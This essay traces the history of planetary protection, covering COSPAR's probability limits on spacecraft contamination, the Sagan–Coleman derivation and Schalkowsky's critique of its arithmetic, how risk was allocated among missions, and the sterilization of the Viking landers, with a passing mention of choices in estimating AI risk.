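# From contamination probabilities to mission categories in planetary protection, and what the change suggests for estimates of AI risk

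## What the contamination rules protect and why they began with a probability

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying living things between worlds. Most of its rules deal with forward contamination, in which a probe carries microbes or organic material from Earth to another planet or moon. In backward contamination, something in the samples a mission brings home harms life on Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets the policy that space agencies follow. From 1964 it wrote the forward rules as limits on the probability of contamination. In 1984 it largely replaced these limits with five mission categories, based on where a mission goes and what it does there. People who try to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence now face a similar choice between estimating the probability of a disaster and tying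 safeguards to categories.

### What contamination would spoil

Backward contamination endangers the Earth, while forward contamination mainly threatens scientific knowledge. If a bacterium from a Florida assembly hall grew on Mars, nobody would fall ill, but biologists might lose their only chance to learn whether Mars had life of its own.

A study group that met in Florence in May 1964, with the astronomer Carl Sagan as its rapporteur, set out the reasoning for preventing contamination in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*. Scientists who look for life elsewhere have only Earth's organisms as a guide, so they build instruments that respond to the properties of those organisms. These instruments will also respond to microbes carried from Earth. Once a contaminated spacecraft has landed, no one can tell whether a positive result from a later one is real. The group also feared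 that Earth microbes could multiply and slowly alter the planet's surface, so that scientists could no longer identify the native organisms or work out how they had lived together. Contaminating a lifeless planet would also be a loss, because its untouched chemistry might show what happens before life begins.

The group concluded that either biologists had to do much of their work first or other scientists had to sterilize their probes. An unsterilized probe sent to study rocks could permanently ruin biological research, while biological experiments do little to disturb later physical ones.

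To show how few microbes contamination might take, the group used a deliberately simple example in which one organism divides every 30 days, with no deaths and no competition. In eight years it doubles about 97 times and leaves about 10^29 descendants, comparable to the number of bacteria on Earth. No real population would grow like that for long, but the example explains why the rules came to concern single organisms. Under the group's assumptions, halving the number of microbes that land only delays the outcome by a month, whereas halving the quantity of a chemical pollutant often roughly halves the harm.

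NASA's history *On Mars* traces these worries to a dinner party that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg attended in Calcutta on 6 November 1957, a month after the launch of Sputnik. Some of the guests hoped that the Soviet Union would mark the anniversary of its revolution with another launch, perhaps at the Moon, which was in eclipse that night. Lederberg left thinking about how far politics would outweigh science in the space programme, and he began circulating memos on contamination. Early in 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences warned that careless first missions could "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". An international committee drafted a code of conduct the same year, and COSPAR, founded in October 1958, took over the problem in 1959.

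### Who applies the rules

COSPAR recommends contamination rules, and the launching nations carry them out. *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017) describes how the rules change: a workshop drafts a resolution, COSPAR's planetary protection panel votes on it, and the Bureau and Council then endorse or reject it. COSPAR also asks its members to report, within six months of a launch, what they did to prevent contamination.

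In the United States the work fell to a NASA official, the planetary quarantine officer, later renamed the planetary protection officer. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) sets out the duties of the post. The officer gave each mission an allocation, meaning its share of the total permitted probability of contamination. The project team then had to show by calculation that its mission's probability was below that allocation. The officer could dictate the values used in the calculation or accept the team's, and reviewed the plans for cleaning, sampling and sterilizing the craft. Lawrence Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, a chapter he wrote while in the post, adds that launch approval depended on an independent check of the team's data.

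Much of that data concerned the bioburden, the number of living microbes on a spacecraft. Nobody can count them all, so technicians swab patches of the surface, rinse the microbes off the swab and scale up the result to the whole craft. In the standard count, which the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* describes, they heat the sample to 80 °C, incubate what is left for 72 hours and count the colonies that appear. The heat selects for spores, a tough dormant form of some bacteria, and the spore count is used as a proxy for the whole bioburden.

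It is a rough stand-in, since as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population may fail to grow in culture, according to the same chapter. A 72-hour test under one set of laboratory conditions also misses slow growers and organisms that need other conditions. Hall points out that microbes tend to sit in clumps, and a simple swab test can record a clump as one cell. The inside of a component is harder to test, because technicians would have to grind up or dissolve the component. For the inside, NASA used 130 spores per cubic centimetre of nonmetallic material, a figure it regarded as cautious. Calculations of the chance of contamination therefore relied on an estimate even before they included anything about Mars.

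### Why the limit could not be zero

NASA began with a nearly absolute rule. An October 1959 directive, which Barengoltz and colleagues quote, required sterilizing any payload that might strike a celestial body.

Dry heat, the preferred method, kills a roughly constant fraction of the surviving spores in each unit of time. Microbiologists express this as a D-value, the time that it takes to cut the population to a tenth. If N₀ spores are present at the start, the expected number after a time t is

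N(t) = N₀ × 10^(−t/D).

At 125 °C, Hall gives a D-value of half an hour for spores on exposed surfaces, one hour for spores trapped between surfaces in contact, and five hours for spores buried inside materials. Before final sterilization, the two Viking landers that the United States launched to Mars in the mid-1970s each had 300,000 spores on their exposed surfaces.

| Hours at 125 °C | Tenfold reductions | Expected surviving spores |
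|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00003 |

Some time after the second hour, the expected number of surviving spores in the last column falls below one and has to be read as a probability. An expected number of 0.3 means that if engineers treated many identical landers this way, about one in four would still carry at least one survivor. After five hours the chance of a survivor is about 3 in 100,000, and after another half hour it is 3 in a million. The formula never reaches zero, however long the heating lasts. As Hall wrote, sterility "is always a matter of probability".

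The formula may also underestimate how many spores survive, because it assumes that the last spores die at the same rate as the first. Some populations could have a resistant tail that survives any practical exposure, which would make it even harder to guarantee that no spores remain. Hall reports that researchers were still looking for such tails in the microbes that naturally settle on spacecraft.

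Ten successive tenfold reductions in the number of spores take five hours on an exposed surface and fifty inside a component, and Hall warned that very stringent treatment could impair the spacecraft's performance. After a run of failures in Ranger, the first American series of lunar probes, critics partly blamed sterilization, and in 1963 NASA settled for clean assembly and surface treatment of its Moon craft. It kept sterilization for craft bound for the planets, where life seemed possible.

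Microbes could also arrive on a flyby or orbiter that is meant to miss the surface. Such a spacecraft may be launched without heat sterilization, and it contaminates the planet only if its guidance fails and it crashes. Engineers can make a crash less likely by aiming wide and building reliable thrusters, but they cannot guarantee that nothing will break.

The chance of contaminating another planet could be zero only if no spacecraft went there. In 1964 COSPAR's Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments stopped short of that, but it proposed that the United Nations declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", open only to spacecraft with certified sterilization, and urged launching nations to plan only flybys for the time being. But flybys can crash too, and biologists wanted landers because they hoped to use them to find life.

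The Florence study group therefore wrote in the COSPAR papers that, although the desirability of sterility was "absolute", the degree of sterility had to rest on a judgement of acceptable risk, so that exploration would "not be impossibly difficult". It chose an acceptable risk for about a decade of landings, assigned values to the biology and to spacecraft reliability, and calculated a limit for each craft from these. Sagan and Sidney Coleman published a derivation of this kind in 1965. The chance of a lander carrying a single living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000. By that standard the lander in the table needs all ten reductions, because nine leave it at 3 in 10,000. For an unsterilized flyby or orbiter, the chance of an accidental impact had to stay below 3 in 100,000.

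Measurements can inform most of the terms in such a calculation, but someone has to choose the acceptable risk. The group acknowledged this, called its biological and engineering values conservative, and expected to revise the limits as knowledge improved.

### The main dates

- **1964:** COSPAR's Resolution 26.5 accepts the two limits from Florence as "tentatively recommended interim objectives".
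- **1969:** COSPAR's Decision No. 16 sets a limit for each planet as a whole, a probability of contamination of no more than 1 in 1,000 (10^-3).
- **1978:** The US National Research Council publishes new and very low estimates of the chance that Earth microbes could grow on Mars.
- **1981:** The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of NASA's planetary probes, issues the proposal by Barengoltz and colleagues to replace most of the calculation with categories.
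- **1984:** COSPAR's Internal Decision 7/84 strikes out the 10^-3 criterion and adopts five mission categories.
- **1992:** The National Research Council endorses the categories and recommends cleanliness levels for Mars landers that refer back to Viking.

The 1964 and 1969 limits apply to different probabilities, so the later one is not simply a looser version of the earlier. The 1964 limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single lander carried anything alive. The 1969 limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance that all missions by all countries, taken together, would contaminate a planet during the period of biological exploration. This was the time for which the planet was to stay clean so that scientists could search it for life. Decision No. 16 assumed that the period would last 20 years, to 1988, and would see 100 missions to or near the planets.

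Accounts differ on when the 10^-3 figure was introduced. Hall, who sat on the Florence study group, dates it to 1964. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) states that a per-planet limit replaced the interim framework in 1967. When COSPAR dropped the criterion in 1984, it referred to the existing guidelines as those of "1964, 1966".

The texts that Stabekis reproduces suggest that COSPAR adopted the 10^-3 objective in 1969. The passage from Resolution 26.5 gives only the two limits for individual spacecraft. In Decision No. 16, printed in its bulletin of July 1969, COSPAR "accepts as the basic objective" the figure of 10^-3. The same decision cites reports by the Consultative Group from 1966 and 1967, which are probably the source of the earlier dates. Revision was certainly under discussion by then. *Estimation of Planetary Contamination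 Probabilities* (Schalkowsky, 1966) cites a NASA position on the 1964 resolution that went to COSPAR's meeting in Vienna in May 1966. The figure may well have circulated for three years before COSPAR formally adopted it.

The JPL report by Barengoltz and colleagues wrongly attributes the figure to the international treaty that the United States signed in 1967, the Outer Space Treaty. The sentence it quotes to that effect is not in the treaty. In the text that the United Nations (2002) reprinted, Article IX obliges states to explore other bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", to avoid adverse changes to the Earth from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. It contains no probability and no period of exploration. The quoted sentence closely matches a NASA policy directive that the report quotes a few lines later, which may explain the mistake.

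The treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination but doesn't define what counts as harmful or how to measure it. COSPAR, not the treaty, had supplied a numerical limit, so in 1984 COSPAR could remove it by its own decision, without amending the treaty.

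## The Sagan–Coleman calculation

The Florence limits came from a short probability calculation by Sagan and Coleman, a theoretical physicist. The study group based its discussion on it in May 1964, a year before the two men published it in *Astronautics and Aeronautics*. They later revised it for a chapter in Pittendrigh, Vishniac and Pearman's *Biology and the Exploration of Mars* (1966). Earlier engineers had simply proposed a number. In 1960, for example, R. W. Davies and M. G. Comuntzis put the acceptable chance of landing one living microbe on Mars at 1 in a million per mission. Sagan and Coleman thought this arbitrary and wanted to derive the limit for each spacecraft from a goal for the whole exploration of Mars.

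Many later writers, including Conley (2022) in *Coleman-Sagan Equation*, give Sagan and Coleman's names to a different formula, which multiplies several factors to estimate one mission's probability of contamination. The 1965 derivation instead starts with an acceptable total risk and calculates a limit for each craft.

### The goal and the symbols

Sagan and Coleman wanted to finish a biological survey of Mars before anyone contaminated the planet. They required a probability of 0.999 that this would happen, which permits a risk of 1 in 1,000. The survey would count as finished once a fixed number of experiments had succeeded, and after that they were willing to risk contamination. They also considered a plan with a fixed number of missions, after which astronauts could land whether or not the experiments had worked. They thought this plan much less desirable, but it leads to the same formula.

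The table uses the symbols of the 1966 chapter and takes its 1965 values from the list in *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, by Samuel Schalkowsky of the Washington firm Exotech.

| Symbol | Meaning | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of completing the experiments before contamination | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| N | Successful experiments needed | 1,200 | 108 |
| x | Experiments on each lander | 20 | 20 |
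| L | Chance that a lander works once it is on the surface | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | Chance that an experiment on a working lander succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M | Chance that one living organism on the surface multiplies and contaminates a significant area | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| n | Unsterilized flybys and orbiters | 30 | 30 |
| σ | Average number of living organisms that a lander releases on the surface | to be found | to be found |
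| I | Chance that a flyby or orbiter hits Mars by accident | to be found | to be found |

Some of these values rested on more evidence than others. In laboratory tests, some microbes from every soil sample survived simulated Martian conditions. Sagan and Coleman took the surviving fraction to be about a tenth, uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Growing on Mars is harder than surviving there, so they lowered M to a hundredth. For E, they had to judge how well biologists could design instruments to detect organisms whose chemistry and form nobody knew.

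### From the goal to the two limits

A lander releases σ living organisms on average, and each has a chance M of contaminating Mars. Both numbers are small, so the chance that one lander contaminates the planet is about σM.

The next step is to count the landers. Each carries x experiments and produces xLE successes on average, so the whole programme needs

m = N / (xLE)

landers. If the landers' outcomes are independent of one another, the chance that none of them contaminates Mars is

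(1 − σM)^m ≈ 1 − σMN / (xLE).

Sagan and Coleman checked this shortcut against an exact calculation for landers with one experiment each. They added up the probabilities of reaching the last success without contamination after each possible number of failures. For small σM, the sum reduces to the same expression.

Flybys and orbiters contribute in a simpler way. An unsterilized craft may carry some ten billion microbes, and if even one in a hundred of those that escape could spread, a crash is practically certain to contaminate Mars. The risk from each craft is therefore just its chance of hitting the planet, I, and the risk from all of them is about nI. Together the two kinds of spacecraft give

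p ≈ 1 − σMN / (xLE) − nI.

This is one equation with two unknowns, σ and I, so it cannot determine both. Sagan and Coleman dealt with this by arbitrarily giving landers half of the permitted risk and flybys and orbiters the other half. The limits are then

σ < xLE(1 − p) / (2MN) and I < (1 − p) / (2n).

With the 1965 values, a lander produces 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 successful experiments on average, so 1,200 successes take 667 landers. Dividing half the permitted risk, 0.0005, among these landers allows each a chance of about 7.5 × 10^-7 of contaminating Mars. Since only one organism in a hundred would spread, a lander may release 7.5 × 10^-5 organisms on average, or one organism for every 13,000 landers. Dividing the other 0.0005 among 30 flybys and orbiters allows each a 1.7 × 10^-5 chance of impact.

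The lander limit is inversely proportional to M, so if the true value of M is ten times smaller, the permitted σ is ten times larger. The impact limit hardly depends on biology, because its derivation needs only the assumption that a crash is certain to contaminate.

### The December 1965 critique

Sagan and Coleman published limits of 2 × 10^-4 for σ and 4 × 10^-5 for I, both more than twice the limits their own values give. Schalkowsky pointed this out to NASA's Bioscience Subcommittee in Atlanta on 16 December 1965. The written version has no author's name on its first page, but Wright's *Bibliography on Planetary Quarantine* (1967) lists it under Schalkowsky's name, dated 3 January 1966.

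Schalkowsky corrected the limits to 0.75 × 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-5, which agree with the figures above after rounding. He attributed the discrepancy largely to using base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. The unsimplified formula has the logarithm of 1/p where the version above has 1 − p. For p = 0.999, the natural logarithm of 1/p is 0.00100 and the base-10 logarithm is 0.00043. Using the base-10 value would have made the limits too low, at about 0.33 × 10^-4 and 0.7 × 10^-5, but the published limits are too high.

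The published figures fit a related mistake. Someone probably multiplied by 2.3, which converts a base-10 logarithm to a natural one, when the logarithm was already natural. Multiplying the correct limits by 2.3 gives 1.7 × 10^-4 and 3.8 × 10^-5, which round to the published figures. Forgetting to halve the permitted risk would explain the first figure but not the second, because it would make the impact limit 3.3 × 10^-5. Schalkowsky's corrected numbers are therefore right, but the mistake he described would have lowered the limits instead of raising them.

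Four months later, Schalkowsky and Cooley (1966), in *Analysis of Planetary Quarantine Requirements*, mentioned only a minor error in the numerical calculations. The impact limit of 4 × 10^-5 nevertheless remained in the 1966 chapter, where the formula beside it still gives 1.7 × 10^-5.

Schalkowsky's other, more serious objection was that the 1965 values require 667 landings, or 741 launches if one in ten fails to deliver its lander to the surface. COSPAR's limits were meant for about a decade of exploration, and Sagan and Coleman had planned for 60 landers.

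The mismatch probably comes from using 1,200 for N. That is the number of experiments attempted, with 20 on each of 60 landers, but N in the formula is the number that succeed. If nine landers in ten work and one in ten of their experiments succeeds, 60 landers produce only 108 successes.

Sagan and Coleman counted this way in their chapter for Pittendrigh and colleagues. They assumed that astronauts would reach Mars in 1984 and that until then two nations would each send three landers at every launch opportunity. That makes about 60 missions, 54 working landers, 1,080 attempts and 108 successes. With N = 108, the formula gives a maximum σ of 8.3 × 10^-4, eleven times the corrected 1965 figure. (They printed 9.3 × 10^-4, which follows from dividing the risk among the 54 working landers instead of all 60.) They provisionally recommended a σ between 10^-4 and 10^-3.

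So the objection holds against the 1965 numbers, and correcting them loosens the lander limit. A related problem remains, because an unsterilized carrier craft, called a bus, takes each lander to Mars and can itself crash there. As Schalkowsky noted, hundreds of landers would therefore need hundreds of buses, and Sagan and Coleman had allowed for only 30 unsterilized craft. If 667 buses each had the permitted 1.7 × 10^-5 chance of impact, the total risk would be 1.1 percent, eleven times the allowance for the entire programme. Even for 60 landers, 30 unsterilized craft are enough only if every bus carries two landers and nobody sends a separate flyby or orbiter.

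The equal split of the permitted risk could also be improved. Heat kills microbes exponentially, so heating a lander slightly longer greatly reduces its risk, while no comparable treatment makes an orbiter less likely to crash. For a programme of 70 landers and 30 unsterilized craft, Schalkowsky and Cooley found that heating the landers 8.4 percent longer, for example 19.8 hours instead of 18.3, would allow each unsterilized craft 1.82 times as much risk.

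The arithmetic was only part of Schalkowsky's case for changing NASA's limits. His main complaint was that a limit on surviving organisms is of little practical use until someone converts it into hours of heating, which requires an estimate of how many microbes were there to begin with. Since the other terms in the calculation were rough guesses, he saw little point in counting spores carefully. He suggested assuming a worst case instead, a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil, which would hold about 2 × 10^12 spores. For 30 such landers, with M at 10^-2 and half the permitted risk available, about fifteen tenfold reductions in the number of spores would be enough. Engineers could then use one heating time for any lander, without spore counts or special clean rooms.

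### How the Florence group chose its numbers

*Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), published during a dispute over whether Earth microbes could grow on Mars, describes how the Florence group worked. C.-G. Hedén of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm chaired the group, and its eight other members came from five countries. The only Soviet member, A. A. Imshenetskii, was ill and did not attend. Each member present gave his best estimate of every parameter in the Sagan–Coleman equation, and the group calculated the resulting values of σ. After further rounds of discussion, the group arrived at a σ of 10^-4.

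The members did not always use Sagan and Coleman's values, and Sagan and colleagues described the result as the group's best opinion. They reported neither the individual estimates nor how far these differed, although they believed that several of the probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. For example, if M ranged from 10^-3 to 10^-1, with the other 1965 values unchanged, the limit for σ would range from 7.5 × 10^-4 down to 7.5 × 10^-6. Sagan and colleagues thought that this uncertainty called for caution, and that anyone who wanted to relax the standard bore the burden of proof.

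COSPAR accepted this figure along with the 3 × 10^-5 limit on accidental impacts, but applied it as a limit on the chance that a lander carried any living organism at all. Sagan and Coleman's σ counts organisms that get out onto the surface, so the two agree only if every organism aboard escapes.

Sagan and Coleman estimated that if a crash broke a lander into pieces 10 centimetres in radius, only about 1.5 in 10,000 of the microbes inside would lie close enough to a broken surface to escape. But a crash would also produce smaller fragments, wind might wear down an intact lander, and microbes might diffuse through solid material over a decade or so. Until someone had measured these effects, Sagan and Coleman wanted designers to assume that every microbe aboard would escape.

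Schalkowsky suspected that the confusion over the number of landings had carried over into COSPAR's limits. Working backwards with M at 10^-2, a total risk of 10^-3 and an equal split, he found that the 10^-4 limit corresponded to a programme of about 555 lander launches. The same calculation allows only 17 flybys and orbiters.

Without the equal split, though, COSPAR's two limits fit the planned programme well. Sixty landers at 10^-4 add a risk of 6 × 10^-5, and 30 flybys and orbiters at 3 × 10^-5 add 9 × 10^-4. The total is 9.6 × 10^-4, just under the permitted 1 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from craft that are not supposed to touch Mars. Sagan and colleagues do not say whether the group reasoned this way, so the fit may be a coincidence.

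COSPAR later revised the limit for landers. In 1967 Sagan and colleagues mentioned a change, and two years later Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, gave the international limit as 10^-3 per lander, ten times looser than the Florence figure. COSPAR's separate limit for a whole planet, set in 1969, was also 10^-3. The per-lander limit is close to what the formula gives for 60 landers.

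The change was slow to reach the literature. Brannen's *A Rational Model for Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (April 1967) still took 10^-4 as the requirement. Brannen pointed out that meeting it meant extrapolating the data through four more tenfold reductions in the microbial population. Sagan himself still cited 10^-4 in a 1968 paper.

### The cost of waiting

The goal behind all these figures covers only what contamination would spoil. The equation omits the science lost if a mission misses its launch opportunity because building a lander that can survive heat sterilization takes too long. Steg and Cornell, of Florida State University, built a model that counts both losses.

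They assumed that politics or money would fix the date of the first crewed landing, so a late start would mean fewer robotic missions. The United States would fly up to 30 landers, whose data are together worth 100 points. Contaminating Mars makes all later data worthless and subtracts a further 100 points. Each mission has a 0.9 chance of landing softly and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of returning good data, so the programme loses 19 points on average even without contamination. Steg and Cornell took M from Sagan and Coleman and tried three assumptions about how the value of the data changes from the first mission to the last.

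| Chance of a living organism aboard | Missions lost to delay | Expected loss, value rising | Expected loss, value constant | Expected loss, value falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0 | 19.46 | 19.43 | 19.36 |
| 10^-3 | 0 | 19.05 | 19.04 | 19.04 |
| 10^-4 | 1 | 19.18 | 21.70 | 39.28 |
| 10^-4 | 3 | 20.05 | 27.10 | 56.18 |

Reducing the chance of an organism aboard from 10^-3 to 10^-4 prevents a loss of about 0.04 points if it causes no delay. A failed mission loses 2.7 points if all missions are equally valuable, and 20 points if the first mission is the most valuable. Steg and Cornell thought the latter assumption was the most appropriate because later, more complex missions depend on early data.

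They also asked how bad contamination would have to be to justify losing one mission for that tenfold improvement. With missions of constant value, the answer was about 9,900 points, or 99 times the value of everything the landers could learn. They probably exaggerated the danger by assuming that every organism aboard escapes and that contamination spreads before the next mission arrives. They concluded that a limit of 10^-2 should be enough if the value of the data is constant or falling, and that the existing standard might be too strict if meeting it forced a delay.

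The model sometimes favours waiting over launching at once. If missions have constant value, the chance of an organism aboard starts at 1 in 10, and losing one mission would lower that chance to 1 in 100, then waiting reduces the expected loss from 23.2 to 22.1 points.

Sagan's side could already draw a reply from *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* (1968), which appeared before Steg and Cornell's article. In it, Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan argued that mistakes about quarantine can cause "irremediable losses". A delayed experiment can still take place later if nobody has contaminated the planet in the meantime. Steg and Cornell's delays destroy data only because the date of the crewed landing is fixed. Levinthal and colleagues wanted an international agreement to hold back astronauts until scientists knew enough to judge the risks. No crew went to Mars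 in 1984, and none has gone since.

Scientists could still study Mars while they waited for a clean lander. Levinthal and colleagues proposed sending orbiters first, then landers, and then missions to bring samples home, so that each stage would improve the risk estimates for the next. The American probe Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, had shown that a craft could do useful work within the 3 × 10^-5 impact limit. An orbiter could look for warm, moist places before anyone chose a landing site. A delay in landing would also do less harm in Steg and Cornell's terms, because orbiters would provide some of the early information.

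The two sides disagreed most about what an uncontaminated Mars is worth. Steg and Cornell weighed contamination against the data from one programme of landers. Levinthal and colleagues included possible future uses of the planet, such as a distant scheme to make its atmosphere habitable with specially bred plants. Stray microbes from Earth might outcompete those plants, and dormant spores could survive until the scheme began, so contamination could do harm even if nothing had grown in the meantime. Someone who values Mars this way could easily put the loss above 9,900 points.

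But Levinthal and colleagues had no estimate of that value, and without one they did not want to pay much more to protect it. They hoped that decision analysis would eventually supply the missing comparison. James Matheson and a colleague had already built two models for choosing Mars missions, a pilot with 60 branching points and a fuller one with about 3,000, but neither included quarantine yet. Levinthal and colleagues doubted that anyone could add it in time for a 1973 mission. Until someone did, they recommended flying only missions whose risks could be estimated within narrow limits, which meant flybys, orbiters and landers sterilized by heat just before launch.

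## Dividing the permitted risk among missions

COSPAR's 1969 limit of 10^-3 applied to a whole planet, but engineers needed a limit for one spacecraft. Before they could decide how long to heat a lander, someone had to divide the permitted risk among countries, then among missions, and then among the parts of each mission. Engineers checked a design against its share of the risk with the contamination formula, a product of factors that many writers credit to Sagan and Coleman.

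### Shares for countries and missions

According to Barengoltz and colleagues, the United States received a permitted contamination probability of 0.44 × 10^-3 for each planet of interest, which left 0.56 × 10^-3 for everyone else. Each country then divided its share among its own missions (Sterns and Tennen, 2006, *The Future of Planetary Protection*).

National shares protect a planet only if every country stays within its own. *Planetary Contamination II*, an article on Soviet and American practice, compared the problem to fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, where each country's policy has to reflect what the others do. If one country lets an unsterilized craft crash on Mars, and the crash is certain to contaminate the planet, careful sterilization by other countries can't make up for it.

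Hall explains that the American quarantine officer based allocations on COSPAR's estimate of how many flights could cause contamination, then adjusted them for the type of mission. The method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers, because reliable guidance could often keep a flyby or orbiter within its allocation without expensive decontamination.

Hall lists the allocations for American missions to Mars and the estimates that followed the early flights.

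| Mission | Launched | Type | Allocation for each craft | Estimate after flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner 3 and 4 | 1964 | Flyby | 4.5 × 10^-5 | Nil |
| Mariner 6 and 7 | 1969 | Flyby | 3 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Mariner 8 | 1971 | Orbiter | 7.1 × 10^-5 | Nil (launch failed) |
| Mariner 9 | 1971 | Orbiter | 7.1 × 10^-5 | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| Viking 1 and 2 | 1975 | Orbiter with lander | 10^-4 | Not yet flown |

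The six craft launched from 1969 onwards had allocations totalling 4.02 × 10^-4, or 91 percent of the American share for Mars. The remaining 3.8 × 10^-5 would not have been enough for a third Viking. Each allocation was a ceiling, and most missions used far less. Mariner 6 and 7 each used an estimated one thousandth of theirs, while Mariner 9 used a little over half. COSPAR's quarantine panel reviewed the running total of these estimates at its annual meetings to see whether the policy needed revision.

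### How a project divided its allocation

NASA let each project decide how to divide its allocation among hardware and phases of flight. According to Wolfson's *Post-Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study* (1977), the Viking project divided the 10^-4 allocated to each spacecraft among large objects that might hit Mars by accident, the lander, and ejecta (material that came off the craft in flight).

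The large objects included the orbiter, the upper stage of the rocket and the two halves of the bioshield, a sealed cover that kept the lander clean after sterilization. Like Sagan and Coleman, engineers assumed that any impact by such an object would contaminate Mars, so they had to prevent impacts. They aimed the upper stage away from Mars and chose orbits that would last.

A lower estimate of the chance that microbes could grow on Mars made no direct difference for these objects. Wolfson points out that it could still help indirectly, because the lander would then need less of the allocation and the project could give the rest to the large objects.

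A JPL diagram for a planetary lander, which Hall reprints, divides a total permitted risk of 31 in a million unevenly. It allots 10 in a million each to the carrier spacecraft, the protective barrier and debris, but only 1 in a million to the landing capsule. Schalkowsky and Cooley had proposed a similar trade-off, with longer heating for landers and more risk allowed for unsterilized craft.

### The seven factors

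Barengoltz and colleagues give the contamination formula as

Pc = Σ m × Pvt × Puv × Pa × Psa × Pr × Pg.

The team multiplies the factors separately for each source of microbes, such as exposed surfaces or the insides of components, and adds the results (the Σ). Strictly, the total is the expected number of microbes that reach the planet and grow there. It is close to the probability of contamination only when it is much smaller than one.

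| Factor | Meaning | How anyone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| m | Living microbes aboard at launch, after any decontamination | Measured on surfaces, estimated inside materials |
| Pvt | Chance that a microbe survives the vacuum and temperatures of space | Measured in the laboratory |
| Puv | Chance that it survives ultraviolet light | Measured, with a model of what is in shadow |
| Pa | Chance that it arrives at the planet | Modelled from the flight path and the reliability of the hardware |
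| Psa | Chance that it survives entry into the atmosphere | Modelled |
| Pr | Chance that it gets out of the spacecraft alive | Partly measured, partly modelled |
| Pg | Chance that it grows and multiplies | Judged |

Hall uses an earlier version, based on work by a COSPAR committee in London in 1967. It has no factor for arrival because he applies it to a lander, which is meant to arrive.

JPL exposed microbes to simulated space vacuum and temperatures for up to 180 days. Hall reports that the killing effect was "neither dramatic nor consistent", so a cautious analyst would set Pvt, the probability that a microbe survives these conditions, close to 1, especially for spores.

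Ultraviolet light is much deadlier, but it kills only the microbes it reaches. The most resistant bacterium in Hall's list needs dozens of times the dose that kills *Escherichia coli*, and a layer of dust or other microbes can shield any species. Viking's engineers still relied on ultraviolet light to kill microbes from the orbiter, to which the lander was exposed after they discarded the bioshield's cap early in the journey to Mars. They rolled the lander 180 degrees halfway through its coast down from orbit so that sunlight would reach every side.

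Heating during atmospheric entry depends on the craft and its path, so each project had to calculate its own Psa. The National Academies note that engineers could also use records of crashes to estimate Pa.

Sagan and Coleman left others to measure the chance that a spacecraft would release its microbes, and Boeing later did some of this work. Its researchers put microbes into pellets of spacecraft material, then smashed the pellets at high speed or sandblasted them. The results supported NASA's specified values for a normal landing on Mars, which were a 1 in 1,000 chance of release for microbes trapped between joined surfaces and 1 in 10,000 for microbes buried inside materials.

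Nobody could test Pg in the same way, because researchers could imitate Martian air and cold in a laboratory but did not know how much water a microbe would find on Mars. Scientists disputed the estimates for years, and the National Academies see "little scientific basis" for them. Because the formula multiplies Pg by the spore count, the same proportional error in either has the same effect on the result.

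### From an allocation to a spore count

An example shows how a project could turn an allocation into a cleaning requirement. All its values are invented except the D-values for heating, which come from Hall.

Suppose a mission has an allocation of 10^-4, and its team sets aside 8 × 10^-5 for the carrier craft and debris, leaving 2 × 10^-5 for the lander. The team splits this equally between microbes on exposed surfaces and microbes buried inside materials. It then divides each half by the product of the six probabilities to get the number of spores the lander may carry at launch.

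| | Exposed | Buried |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted risk | 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Pvt | 0.5 | 1 |
| Puv | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pa | 1 | 1 |
| Psa | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pr | 0.4 | 10^-4 |
| Pg | 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Product of the six probabilities | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| **Permitted spores at launch** | **100** | **10,000** |
| Spores before heating | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tenfold reductions needed | 3 | 2 |
| Hours at 125 °C | 1.5 | 10 |

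A buried spore is a hundred times less likely to contaminate Mars than an exposed one, but buried spores determine the heating time because they are much harder to kill. During the ten hours of heating they require, the number of exposed spores falls tenfold twenty times, far more than necessary. The team could therefore transfer almost all of the exposed spores' permitted risk to the buried ones. That would allow nearly 20,000 buried spores and shorten the heating to about eight and a half hours, without increasing the lander's total permitted risk.

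The choice of Pg matters more. If Pg were 10^-4 instead of 10^-5, the original division would require 15 hours of heating. If it were 10^-7, the buried spores would need no heating and the exposed ones would need half an hour.

### The Viking landers

The Viking project sampled each lander at six stages between testing in Denver and final enclosure in Florida, taking about 250 samples at a time. A computer system tracked each lander's components and their estimated spore loads. According to the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*, the exposed surfaces of each lander had on average fewer than 300 spores per square metre and fewer than 300,000 in total. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Europa* (2000) traces both figures to the project's 1975 analysis.

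Workers then sealed each lander in its bioshield and heated it for 30 hours at a minimum of 111.7 °C. The project credited this with reducing the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, from the earlier count of 300,000 to 30. It based the factor on how well a test species, *Bacillus subtilis*, withstands heat, and nobody counted the surviving spores. Both 300,000 and 30 later became standards for Mars landers.

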